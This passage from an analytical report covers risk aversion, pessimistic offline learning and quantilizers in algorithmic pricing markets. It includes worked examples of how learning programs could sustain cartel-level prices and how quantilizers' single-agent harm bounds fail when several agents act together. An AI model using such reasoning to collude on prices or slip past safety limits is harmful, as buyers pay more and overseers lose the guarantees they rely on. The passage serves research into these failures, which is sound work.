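Suppose two growers sell the same fruit, and each decides how many crates to pick before knowing how strong demand will be. After costs, a crate earns $12, minus $1 for every crate the two growers bring to market, plus or minus a random amount. The market is the same as in the earlier example of strategic risk aversion, except that the growers now worry about demand instead of each other.

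The random amount applies to every crate, so a grower with six crates has twice as much at stake as a grower with three, and its profit has four times the variance. If a risk-averse grower picks q crates and its rival picks r, it values its choice as follows:

value = q × (12 − q − r) − (k/2) × q²

Here k is the grower's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the random amount. A small increase in output changes average profit by 12 − 2q − r per crate and raises the penalty by kq per crate, so the grower's best choice is the output at which the two are equal. If the growers are alike, each picks 12/(3 + k) crates. In the table, buyers' surplus is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they pay.

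| k | Crates per grower | Average margin per crate | Average profit per grower | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $4 | $16 | $32 |
| 1 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 3 | 2 | $8 | $16 | $8 |

At k = 1, the growers produce exactly as much as a cartel would, as the firms in the earlier example did. The growers have to be fairly cautious for this to happen, since each would give up a quarter of its average profit to get rid of the risk.

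At k = 3, the growers hold back so much that their profit falls back to $16, the same as under full competition, and the profit index is 0. But buyers have lost three-quarters of their surplus, which an investigator who looked only at profits would miss.

Caution raises a grower's average profit only if its rival is cautious too. The table lists both growers' average profits, grower A's first, when each grower either ignores risk or has a k of 1.

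| | B ignores risk | B is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **A ignores risk** | $16, $16 | $23.04, $11.52 |
| **A is cautious** | $11.52, $23.04 | $18, $18 |

An owner who cares only about average profit does better with a program that ignores risk, whatever program the rival uses. Two such owners would therefore tend to choose programs that ignore risk, and buyers would benefit. A safety rule that required every program to be cautious would prevent this, and so might a single supplier that sold the same cautious program to both owners.

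### Sellers who set prices

Now suppose two bakeries sell different kinds of bread, and that baking costs nothing. If a bakery charges p and its rival charges r, it sells 12 − p + r/2 loaves on average, plus or minus a random number. An unexpected lost sale costs the bakery p, so its profit varies more at a higher price:

value = p × (12 − p + r/2) − (k/2) × p²

In equilibrium, each bakery charges 12/(1.5 + k). Without risk aversion, the price is $8, and each bakery sells 8 loaves and earns $64. At k = 0.5, the price falls to $6, and each sells 9 loaves and earns $54. Buyers gain $34 in total, while the bakeries lose $20 between them. A cartel would charge $12, so caution has moved the bakeries further from the cartel benchmark. (The two models measure k in different units, so equal values don't mean equal caution.)

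The result reverses if the bakeries can predict demand but must set their prices before they know what flour will cost. Each loaf they sell then adds to their risk, and they can reduce that risk by charging more and selling less. To keep the numbers comparable, let p be the margin above average cost, and let the penalty be k/2 times the square of the number of loaves sold. The equilibrium margin is then:

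p = 12 × (1 + k) / (1.5 + k/2)

This is $8 without risk aversion and $12 at k = 1, the cartel level. Buyers' surplus falls from $128 to $72.

*Risk-Averse Firms in Oligopoly* (Asplund, 2002) gives a general account of these reversals. A risk-averse firm wants to do well when conditions are bad. If the risk is weak demand, it therefore favors a lower price or a smaller output. If the risk is high costs, it favors selling less, through either a smaller output or a higher price.

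| Source of risk | Firms choose quantities | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Buyers pay more | Buyers pay less |
| Cost per unit | Buyers pay more | Buyers pay more |

This is why Asplund finds that risk aversion always softens competition only when the cost per unit is uncertain. When demand is uncertain, risk aversion can raise or lower prices. Making a pricing program risk-averse might therefore lower prices at an online shop that knows what its stock cost but not how many people will buy it, and raise them at an energy supplier that promises a fixed price before it knows its own costs.

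### Margins that survive undercutting

*Bertrand competition under cost uncertainty* (Wambach, 1999) finds that risk-averse sellers can keep a positive margin even when they offer identical goods. Price competition should be strongest in that case, because the seller with the lowest price wins every customer.

Suppose two insurers offer the same policy and buyers want 6,000 policies in total. Neither insurer knows the average claim in advance, so an error in its estimate affects every policy it sells. Each insurer subtracts a penalty for this risk from its profit. If it sells q thousand policies, the penalty is q²/2 thousand dollars.

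If both insurers charge a margin of $3, each sells 3,000 policies and makes $9,000, which is worth $4,500 after the penalty. An insurer that undercut slightly would sell all 6,000 policies and make almost $18,000, but the penalty would also be $18,000. Neither therefore has a reason to undercut, even though doing so would nearly double its average profit. Any shared margin between $1.50 and $4.50 is stable for the same reason, as long as an insurer that undercuts has to serve everyone who comes.

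*Uncertain Costs and Vertical Differentiation in an Insurance Duopoly* (Raykov, 2014) describes two insurers that choose both the quality and the price of their cover. Their margin rises with their risk aversion and with their uncertainty about claims. Buyers may also suffer because both insurers offer the lowest quality if quality costs enough to provide and buyers value it little enough.

But a higher margin can sometimes protect buyers. Raykov recounts that competition among American fire insurers drove premiums so low that many insurers failed after the great fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872. A policyholder whose insurer fails after a fire could easily lose more than the low premiums had saved.

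### How large the effect might be

The worked examples use strong risk aversion to make its effects easy to see. An earlier version of Asplund's paper, in *Essays in Industrial Economics* (1995), includes numerical examples with much smaller effects. With two firms that choose quantities, risk aversion lowers each firm's output from 0.417 to 0.411, about 1.4%. The growers' formula gives the same reduction when k is about 0.04. With two firms that set prices under uncertain demand, risk aversion lowers the price from 0.1684 to 0.1676, about 0.5%. Firms in the first example would give up only about 2% of their average profit to avoid the risk, so the effect is small partly because they are only mildly cautious.

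There is little evidence from real firms. Asplund cites a 1989 survey by Schmalensee covering ten studies of whether riskier firms or industries are more profitable. Five found that they are, two found the opposite, and three found no significant relationship. Even the positive results may arise because very unprofitable firms in risky industries go bankrupt and drop out of the data.

A firm's caution can also change over time if it becomes more risk-averse as it gets poorer, as many economic models assume. Asplund shows that a risk-neutral rival can exploit this. If the firms choose quantities, the rival has a reason to produce extra now, which reduces the cautious firm's profit and makes it hold back more later. Buyers would benefit from the extra output at first, then face higher prices as competition softened. This tactic might work against a program whose caution depended on its accumulated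 profit, but it wouldn't work against one with a fixed risk penalty.

### What happens when there are more sellers

In the growers' market, the harm from risk aversion shrinks as more growers join. With N growers, each picks 12/(N + 1 + k) crates. The table compares growers that ignore risk with growers whose k is 1.

| Growers | Margin if they ignore risk | Margin if they are cautious | Buyers' loss from caution |
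|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $14.00 |
| 10 | $1.09 | $2.00 | $9.50 |
| 50 | $0.24 | $0.46 | $2.64 |

Each grower produces less as others join, and the grower's penalty depends on the square of how much it produces. With 50 growers, each picks less than a quarter of a crate and has very little at risk.

The insurers' margins can last much longer as the number of insurers grows. When many insurers share the 6,000 policies, each carries little risk, but any insurer that undercut the rest would still take on the risk of all 6,000. The highest stable margin falls from $4.50 with two insurers to $3.30 with ten, and never drops below $3. Lower margins are also stable, so prices could still be low in a market with many insurers.

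*Price competition under cost uncertainty* (Brandts) reports a laboratory experiment with groups of two, three and four sellers who did not know each other's costs. Prices fell as the number of sellers rose, but on average they stayed above cost. This fits the idea that margins can survive price competition, but it doesn't show that risk aversion is the cause, because sellers who don't know their rivals' costs have some reason to charge more than their own cost even if they ignore risk.

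Risk aversion can also change the number of sellers. In one of Asplund's examples, shops that set prices must first pay to enter the market. With an entry cost of 0.0742, two risk-neutral shops enter and charge 0.1684. If the shops are risk-averse, only one enters, because two competing shops would each earn too little to justify the risk, and it charges 0.1724. Risk aversion would have lowered the price with the same number of shops, but here it raises the price by keeping a competitor out.

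The reverse can happen with quantities. Because cautious firms compete less hard, a market can sometimes support four of them but only three risk-neutral firms, and the four together then produce about 6% more than the three would. In these examples, both reversals occur only within a narrow range of entry costs.

### Learning sellers with a built-in risk measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from models of firms that already know their best choice. A few simulations instead train programs with an explicit risk measure, usually conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. A seller using CVaR might judge each level of output by the average of its worst 40% of results.

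In *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained two such sellers to choose quantities. The price was 2 minus their total output, and each unit cost 0.2 plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller A considered only its worst 40% of results, and seller B only its worst 80%. The random amount averaged 0.5, but A acted as if it were 0.8 and B as if it were 0.6.

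The sellers learned to produce close to 0.267 and 0.467 units, whereas risk-neutral sellers would produce 0.433 each. Wang and colleagues measured only how closely the sellers approached equilibrium, but their cost function is enough to calculate who gained and who lost:

| | Risk-neutral | Trained with CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Seller A's average profit | 0.188 | 0.151 |
| Seller B's average profit | 0.188 | 0.264 |
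| Buyers' surplus | 0.376 | 0.269 |

Buyers lose 28% of their surplus, and the less cautious seller gains the most. If both sellers considered only their worst 35% of results, they would produce exactly the cartel output.

This is evidence that designed caution can restrict output even without learning errors. At each step, the sellers used every random cost they had seen to recalculate the results of their current output, and they knew how changing their output would affect those results. They didn't have to rely on a few unlucky trials, as the over-pruning traders did. But the game is very simple, and nobody has shown that sellers in a more realistic market would behave the same way.

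The choice of risk measure also affects how prices change as the number of sellers grows. The variance penalty shrinks faster than output, so it hardly matters to a small seller. In Wang and colleagues' game, CVaR works like an extra cost on every unit, however few a seller produces. If a very large number of sellers all considered their worst 40% of results, the price would settle near 1.0 instead of 0.7, so competition alone would not remove the harm.

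Risk aversion can also make the outcome harder to predict. Wang and colleagues give an example of a game that has one equilibrium ordinarily but infinitely many when the players consider only their worst 50% of results. For firms that set prices, *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) finds that a single equilibrium is harder to guarantee when the firms are more risk-averse or their products are closer substitutes. If several equilibria exist, the same cautious programs might settle on different prices in different markets.

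*Asymmetric Feedback Learning in Online Convex Games* (2023) trained one risk-averse seller alongside one that ignored risk and also measured how far they were from equilibrium. Neither of these simulations of learning sellers measured harm to buyers.

### Electricity markets

A wind farm often sells power a day ahead, and if the wind then drops, it has to buy the missing power at whatever the market price is at that point. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market* (2022) describes a way to train a bidding program to account for this kind of risk. The training subtracts a conditional value at risk (CVaR) penalty from the program's estimates of future reward, and increases the penalty's weight whenever the risk exceeds a chosen limit.

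The effect on buyers may depend on who is bidding. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes a model of microgrids (small local power networks). When the price of risk was higher, microgrids with uncertain supplies such as wind bid more cautiously, while those with more dependable resources bid more aggressively. The more dependable microgrids could make up for some of the power that the others held back.

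*Optimal bidding of uncertain renewable electricity in sequential markets* (Ashour Novirdoust, Hoffmann-Willers and Keutz, 2025) calculates the harm to buyers, though its producers solve for the best bid instead of learning it. These producers sell some of their renewable power a day ahead, then sell the rest once they know how much they have. If demand is high enough, risk-averse producers with market power hold back more from the day-ahead sale. With two producers and the paper's example settings, this raises the day-ahead price from about €49.30 to €51.10 per megawatt-hour.

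Consumers lose from the higher price. If conventional power stations can easily adjust their output, producers gain everything that consumers lose. If they can't, some of the loss benefits nobody. The effect disappears when there are very many renewable producers, but this result might depend on how risk aversion is modelled. Ashour Novirdoust and colleagues used variance in place of CVaR because they couldn't solve the CVaR version algebraically. A variance penalty matters less to smaller producers, so the effect might persist with more producers under CVaR.

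*Valuing Uncertainties in Wind Generation* (Shen and Ilic, 2022) simulates a power system where wind makes up 22% of capacity and wind farms use CVaR to choose their offers. These wind farms don't learn either. The table gives average payments over two days. The total paid to all generators is a rough guide to what buyers pay.

| Wind farms' caution | Paid to all generators | Paid to wind farms |
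|---|---|---|
| Mild | $594 million | −$9.6 million |
| Medium | $685 million | −$0.6 million |
| Strong | $682 million | $10.2 million |

Total payments were 15% higher with strong caution than with mild caution. But the mildly cautious wind farms lost money, probably because they relied on crude price estimates, so some of the apparent saving to buyers came from the wind farms' mistakes. Under a more conventional method, which limits how much power wind farms can offer, total payments were between $652 million and $676 million. Shen and Ilic describe the overall increase as about 1%, in return for much steadier income for generators.

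They also point out a problem for regulators, who can penalise a generator for offering power above its running cost, since this may be an attempt to raise prices. A wind farm costs almost nothing to run, so one that adds a charge for the risk of a shortfall could appear to be abusing its market power. Regulators could find it difficult to tell risk aversion from market abuse. In the growers' market, for instance, growers with a k of 1 produce exactly as much as a cartel.

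## Does pessimistic learning from past records preserve high prices?

Unlike risk aversion, pessimism depends on which prices a seller has already tried. It matters most when a seller's program learns only from past records, because the program can't try other prices. Pessimism then favors keeping prices high if the records come from a market with high prices, and keeping them low if the records come from a price war.

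### Learning without experiments

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log of past situations, actions and rewards, so the agent can't try out actions during training. In the university lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jamieson gives several reasons to train this way. For example, a program that experimented with doses in intensive care could harm patients.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a Meta system that bids for advertising space on behalf of advertisers. Meta trains it entirely on past data because even a slightly poor bidding program could lose millions of dollars within hours. In *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2022) used past applications to train a program that sets interest rates on car loans, without running any price experiments.

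The simplest way to use a log is to choose the action with the highest average reward. But an action with only a few records may have a high average by luck, and a program that looks for the highest average will tend to find such lucky cases. Jamieson calls this the "exploitation trap". The lower-confidence-bound rule avoids it by subtracting a penalty for thin evidence:

score = average reward − c / √n

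Here n is the number of times the action appears in the log, and c sets the degree of pessimism. Quadrupling the number of records halves the penalty. If c is large enough, the action's true average is very probably at least as high as its score. For a single choice, Jamieson's proof implies that the agent's choice is then worse than the best action by at most twice the best action's penalty. The agent therefore does well if the log contains many examples of the best action, even if it contains few of the others.

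Conservative Q-learning applies a similar idea to neural networks, which can greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from their training data. During training, it lowers the estimates for all actions, especially those that look best, and raises the estimates for actions in the log. For example, if a network's estimate is 5 for a logged price and 6 for an unlogged one, the net effect is to raise the first estimate and lower the second. The program will then choose the unlogged price only if it looks much better.

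### How two shops keep a high price

Suppose two shops each have a log of 400 days at $10 and four days at $8. The table shows their scores with c set at 4 and profits in thousands of dollars.

| Price | Days in log | Average profit | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 400 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| $8 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Both shops keep charging $10, so their new records contain only that price. After another 400 days, the score for $10 has risen to 4.86, while the score for $8 is still 4.0. Neither shop tests its belief that $8 is the worse choice. Eight more days at $8 with the same average profit would have reversed the ranking. So would a value of c below about 2.2.

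The single-agent guarantee holds throughout, because it allows each shop to fall short by as much as 4.0 and the shops give up only about 1.0 by not undercutting. But it covers only each shop's own profit. If demand changes linearly between the two prices in the earlier pricing table, 1,000 customers a day pay $2 more than they would if both shops charged $8, and another 160 who would have bought at $8 buy nothing.

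Unlike the over-pruning traders, these shops have a roughly correct average for the action they avoid. Sellers can also settle on the wrong price without being pessimistic. Chica and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Rothschild that even a seller who experiments optimally may do so, because it learns about a price only by charging it.

If the shops ignored the penalty and compared averages, both would cut to $8 at first. But the average of 6.0 for $8 came from days when the rival charged $10. With both at $8, each earns 4.64, and after 12 days the average for $8 falls below 5.0. If the shops update their averages daily, both then return to $10 and stay there, so removing the pessimism would have given customers less than two weeks of lower prices.

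This happens because the log leaves out the rival's price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) makes a similar point about sellers that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales. It proves that if such sellers first experiment within a certain range of similar prices, they all end up above the competitive price, even without pessimism or punishment.

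If each log records the rival's price, averaging shops can learn that $8 earns more whether the rival charges $10 or $8, so they would settle at $8. Pessimistic shops with the same log would keep charging $10 because they have only four records of undercutting. Pessimism alone would then be responsible for the high price.

### When the log comes from a price war

Suppose the log contains 400 days on which both shops charged $8 and earned 4.64 each, and four days on which both charged $10 and earned 5.0. The scores are 4.44 for $8 and 3.0 for $10, so pessimistic shops keep the low price. If the log leaves out the rival's price, shops that compare averages would switch to $10, so pessimism protects customers here.

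The lower-confidence-bound rule preserves whatever price is most common in the log. Whether this harms customers depends on how the firms set prices when the log was recorded. Training on a log from a competitive market would tend to keep prices competitive, while training on a log from a cartel could keep prices high after the cartel had ended.

Small random changes in price could weaken this effect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023) describes training a bidding program with conservative Q-learning on data from a system that added small random variations to its usual bids. If the two shops did the same with their prices, each might have 200 days at $10 and 200 at $9.80. The penalties would then be equal, and the shops would choose $9.80 because it earns about $135 a day more. Repeating the process could lower prices in small steps, as long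 as the logs were large enough for such small differences to show.

### Prices the seller has never charged

A log may contain no records of the best price. Bian, Wang and Qi (2024) study this problem for a single seller in *A Tale of Two Cities*. Standard pessimism ignores missing prices. Their refined version limits how much the seller could sell at a missing price, using the fact that customers generally buy less as the price rises.

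Suppose a shop without rivals sells 500 units a day at $10 and 780 at $6, and has never charged $8. At $8 it would sell between 500 and 780 units. The last column of the table shows the most the shop could lose by choosing each price instead of a better one.

| Price | Lowest possible revenue | Highest possible revenue | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4,680 | $4,680 | $1,560 |
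| $8 | $4,000 | $6,240 | $1,000 |
| $10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,240 |

The refined pessimistic rule chooses $10, the price with the best worst case. Bian and colleagues also propose an opportunistic rule, which minimises the largest possible regret and here chooses $8.

Refined pessimism provably never prefers a price missing from the records to the higher recorded price used to calculate its worst case, even if the missing price is actually the best. Suppose a seller has records at $10 and $6 but not at $8. In the worst case, cutting the price from $10 to $8 attracts no new customers, so the seller earns less on each sale. More records at $10 and $6 wouldn't change this, because they can't show how many people would buy at $8.

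In the simulations, a seller had ten possible prices and 15 units of stock. Standard pessimism, conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions like those in the log, never chose a price missing from the log. Refined pessimism did so only when the missing price was the highest one. It can therefore try a price above any in its log, but it seems unable to try a missing price that is lower than a recorded one. Standard pessimism doesn't have this bias towards high prices.

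But pessimism can also preserve low prices. In another set-up, the log came from a seller that charged about half the best price, and none of the pessimistic methods chose a price outside the log. The opportunistic rule did especially well here, which means more revenue for the seller but probably higher prices for customers.

Bian and colleagues also tested the methods on fares for flights from New York to Charlotte. They treated a fare of $757 as missing because it appeared only twice in the data. In simulations based on the other fares, the opportunistic rule earned the most and standard pessimism the least. The opportunistic rule sometimes chose the $757 fare, which conservative Q-learning could not choose.

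This is good evidence that pessimistic sellers neglect untested prices, but the study measures revenue, not what customers gain or lose. It also doesn't include rival sellers, whose reactions could make a price cut more or less profitable than one would estimate from the log.

### What a log can reveal about competition

A single pessimistic learner does well if its log covers the best policy well. But for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that the log must cover an equilibrium and also every way one player could deviate from it while the other does not.

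The proof uses two games whose payoffs differ for only one of the four pairs of moves. If the log leaves out that pair, no learning method can distinguish the games, although they have different equilibria. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, every method must be off by at least 0.25 in one of the games, however much data it has.

The two shops could face the same problem. Suppose their log records what happens when both charge $10 and when one undercuts the other, but never when both charge $8. If each shop would earn 4.64 when both charge $8, that pair of prices is an equilibrium. If each would earn only 3.0, it isn't, because a shop could earn 3.4 by going back to $10. The log is the same in either case. It contains evidence that undercutting is profitable when both charge $10, but the pessimistic shops give that evidence too little weight.

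Both shops can gain at their customers' expense, so pricing belongs to a wider class of games. Cui and Du's *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022) shows that the same coverage is enough for these games. For each joint strategy, the method makes a pessimistic estimate of what each player earns and an optimistic estimate of what that player could earn by deviating. It picks the joint strategy with the smallest total gap between the two.

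This mixture of optimism and pessimism doesn't necessarily bring prices down. When both shops charge $10, the gap for each is 8.0 − 4.8, or 3.2. If profits can be anything from 0 to 8, the gap for each shop when both charge $8 is 8.0, because the log has no records of that pair. Of the four pairs of prices, the method would choose $10 for both shops. This wouldn't violate its guarantee, which requires coverage that the log doesn't have.

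Checking whether a log has enough coverage is not easy either. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, point out that the usual condition is circular, because one must already know the equilibrium to tell whether the data cover it. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adds that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, what each player knows also affects which records the log must contain.

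Chen and Zhang replace the explicit penalty for thin evidence with one for departing from a known reference policy. Their method can still preserve high prices if the reference is the shop's past behaviour. With a moderate penalty, a shop that used to charge $8 on 1% of days would charge it on about 3%, even though undercutting at that price earns $1,000 a day more. The designer would have to make the penalty between four and five times weaker for the shop to charge $8 on half of all days.

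Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use caution to choose between possible equilibria. They train several models of the game on the same log and penalise strategies for which the models' predictions disagree. In a bargaining game, this method tended to get closer to a true equilibrium than other offline methods did. In a repeated pricing game, where both high and low prices can be equilibria, it would probably favour whichever prices the log covered better.

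### When separately trained programs meet

Offline learning could also undermine high prices, because agents trained on old records often fail to coordinate. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If their records contain both conventions, one robot may learn to keep left and the other to keep right.

*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) finds that existing methods fail even in a simple repeated coordination game. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) traces such failures to agents that learn the best response to their partners' logged actions. *CODA* (2026) explains that the partners' policies change during training while the log stays the same, so each agent adapts to its partners' old behaviour.

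The agents in these studies share a goal, so they suffer when they fail to coordinate, but when sellers fail to coordinate, customers can benefit. When the two averaging shops cut their prices at the same time, each expects the other to keep charging $10, and both earn less than they expected. The 2023 paper's remedy is to let agents practise together in a simulation learned from the log. This works well for teams, but pricing programs might use the same practice to learn to keep prices high.

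Some evidence suggests that high prices don't easily survive a change of rival. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports that collusion disappeared when pricing programs met rivals they hadn't trained with, and further learning did not restore it. But *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) cites other experiments in which collusion returned after about 40,000 rounds. These programs learned by interacting with rivals, not from a fixed log with a penalty for thin evidence.

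Luo and colleagues also found less collusion among Q-learning sellers that started with pessimistic estimates. They interpret the low estimates as a belief that the rival is unlikely to cooperate. A seller with that belief has less reason to keep its own price high. This finding need not contradict the worry about pessimism, because the lower-confidence-bound rule works differently. It lowers the estimated value of actions the seller has rarely tried, such as cutting the price in a high-price market.

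### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained rival sellers with explicit pessimism and measured the harm to buyers. The closest is *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 48 advertisers bidding for space on a platform. In one setting, all the advertisers use the same bidding policy. The paper tests methods including batch-constrained Q-learning and measures the platform's revenue as well as the advertisers' results.

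The platform is an outsider here because low bids reduce its revenue but not the advertisers' rewards. Yang and colleagues set a minimum price to stop advertisers from colluding on low bids. This is sensible for a platform protecting its revenue, but it prevents the harm that a test of pessimism would need to measure. A useful first step would be to remove the minimum price and compare simulations with and without the penalty.

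A fuller test could use two simulated sellers in a market where the competitive and cartel prices are known. Researchers would prepare one log with mostly high prices and another with mostly competitive ones. Both logs would record the rival's price and include at least a few examples of every pair of prices. The researchers would then train one pair of sellers with the lower-confidence-bound rule and another with simple averages, on the same data. After each round of selling, they would add the new records to the logs and retrain the sellers.

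If the pessimistic pair kept prices high while the averaging pair competed, pessimism would be the cause. If both pairs kept prices high, the cause would more likely be the log or the way the sellers learned from it. Training on the competitive log would test whether pessimism can also keep prices low. Researchers should also vary the strength of the penalty, since a mild one may protect a seller from lucky errors without preventing a well-supported price cut.

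Lopes de Moraes and De Losso warn that market data can't show why prices are high, because the data cover only what the programs normally do. The test should therefore also include a forced price cut, like those in Tran and Yu's audit, to check for punishment.

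## Do limits on each agent limit the group? Quantilizers tested

Unlike a pessimistic program, which avoids prices it has rarely tried, a quantilizer can choose anything a trusted person might choose, but at most a fixed number of times as often as that person would. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. A quantilizer has a proven limit on harm that covers even harms nobody has thought to list, but the proof applies to only one agent. Several quantilizers can together do far more harm than their separate limits suggest.

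Quantilizers are meant to avoid the dangers of searching too hard for the best score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal tends to cause a catastrophe. They prove this under conditions in which simple or random behaviour would be safe. Asking for a result that is good enough may not help. In a research agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine telling a system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would satisfy the instruction.

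### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer supplies a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how often a trusted manager takes each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected reward and keeps the best fraction q, measured by trusted probability, not by the number of actions. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

Suppose a pharmacy's program sets the price of a medicine with q at 0.2:

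| Price | Expected daily profit | How often the manager charges it | How often the quantilizer charges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $900 | 5% | 25% |
| $10 | $850 | 15% | 75% |
| $8 | $800 | 50% | 0% |
| $6 | $700 | 30% | 0% |

The quantilizer earns $862.50 a day on average, against $782.50 for the manager and $900 for a program that always picks the most profitable price. Suppose that 20 patients go without the medicine whenever it costs $12, and that nobody considered this when designing the program. On average, one patient a day goes without it under the manager, five under the quantilizer and 20 under the profit-maximising program.

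The general proof takes one line. Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and h(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. The quantilizer takes a with probability Q(a), which is γ(a)/q for actions within the best fraction and zero for the rest. (An action on the border gets a partial share.) Q(a) is therefore never more than γ(a)/q, and so:

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] × h(a) = (1/q) × trusted expected harm

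MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, explains that expected harm is at most ten times the trusted level when q is 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q is 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know what h is.

No other method offers a better trade-off than quantilization between reward and a guaranteed limit on harm, as *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains. If all the hidden harm comes from the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, expected harm rises by the same factor, so guaranteeing a limit on harm requires capping that factor. Given the cap, an agent gets the most reward by raising the probability of its best actions to the limit and dropping the others. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the reward isn't a substitute, because the agent may still take the same action every time.

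The guarantee fails if some hidden effects are good. Suppose a shop's customers lose $100 on nine days out of ten and gain $900 on the tenth, when the manager holds a sale. Their average loss is zero, so a quantilizer with q at 0.5 should cause an average loss of at most twice zero, which is also zero. But if sales are unprofitable, the quantilizer never holds one, and customers lose $100 every day. The designer can restore the guarantee by counting each day with a sale as zero loss and each day without one as a loss of $1,000. The trusted loss then averages $900 a day, which makes the limit $1,800. That limit protects no one, because the loss on any day is at most $1,000.

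Quantilizers are still mostly theoretical. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them more as a tool for exploring the problem than as a design someone could build. In a discussion of Forethought's essay on risk-averse AIs, one of its authors called training a quantilizer an open problem. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests an easier method that is almost as good: drawing several actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best. With ten draws, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution, because it has only ten chances to be drawn.

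### From one agent to five

If each agent's harm depends only on its own action, the guarantee extends to any number of agents. If programs set prices at five pharmacies in five distant towns, each with q at 0.2, the expected number of patients left without medicine in each town is at most five times what it would be under the pharmacy's manager. The same bound therefore holds for the total, even if the programs tend to raise prices on the same days.

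But harm often depends on what the agents do together. If N agents quantilize independently, each can make its own action 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply:

probability of a joint action ≤ (1/q)^N × its trusted probability

In a hypothetical market with five sellers of heating fuel, each seller's manager independently charges a very high price on 10% of days. Every seller has some loyal customers who pay whatever it asks, so the very high price earns it the most regardless of what the others charge. Poorer households buy from any seller that is cheaper, so they go cold only if all five charge the very high price.

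The five managers would all charge the very high price on the same day with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which is about one day in 274 years. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the best tenth of its manager's choices, which here is always the very high price, so all five quantilizers charge it every day. Each makes that price ten times as likely, the most its guarantee allows, but together they make the harm 100,000 times as likely. This increase equals the formula's maximum, so no proof could give a lower general limit.

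The increase is smaller when fewer sellers are enough to cause the harm. The table shows how often at least a given number of the five sellers charge the very high price.

| Sellers needed to cause harm | Days with harm under the managers | Days with harm under quantilizers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 100% | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 8.1% | 100% | 12 times |
| 3 | 0.86% | 100% | 117 times |
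| 4 | 0.046% | 100% | 2,174 times |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100% | 100,000 times |

Markets are especially exposed to this problem because customers rely on being able to switch sellers. One cheap seller can protect them from several expensive ones, so the worst harm occurs when every seller is expensive at once, which is very rare under the managers. Impact penalties have a related weakness when harm is overdetermined, as in the collapse of the fishery.

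Quantilizers also work best when most of the attractive actions are harmless. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, find that quantilizers may cope better with faulty rewards when high-reward states far outnumber those where the reward is wrong. In the fuel market, however, the most rewarding action is the one that can leave households without heat.

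The result can be even worse if the managers coordinate. Suppose two pharmacies take turns opening on Sundays. A designer who copies each manager separately learns only that each pharmacy closes on half of all Sundays. If closing saves money, two quantilizers with q = 0.5 both close every Sunday. The managers never both closed, so the real trusted level is zero and no multiple of it covers this outcome. The formula is still correct, but it compares the quantilizers with managers who choose independently, who would both close on a quarter of Sundays.

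### One agent making many choices

The same multiplication applies to a single quantilizer that chooses repeatedly. If one fuel seller quantilizes separately each morning with q at 0.1, a particular sequence of five daily prices can become 100,000 times as likely as it would be if the seller's manager set the prices. This matters if customers can cope with one expensive day but not with five in a row.

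According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. She also studied a series of independent choices whose harms add up, like those of the five pharmacies in distant towns. The example of the five fuel sellers applies the same reasoning to agents instead of days.

A single agent can solve the problem by treating the whole week's prices as one choice. It ranks complete weekly plans and picks from the best tenth, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. Competing sellers can't do this separately because none of them sets all the prices.

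### Copying a harmful industry

So far the managers' own behaviour has been fairly harmless. If it isn't, even a single quantilizer gives little protection. With q at 0.1, the guarantee is only that the quantilizer does nothing more than ten times as often as the managers do. If the managers do something harmful on at least 10% of days, the guarantee allows the quantilizer to do it every day.

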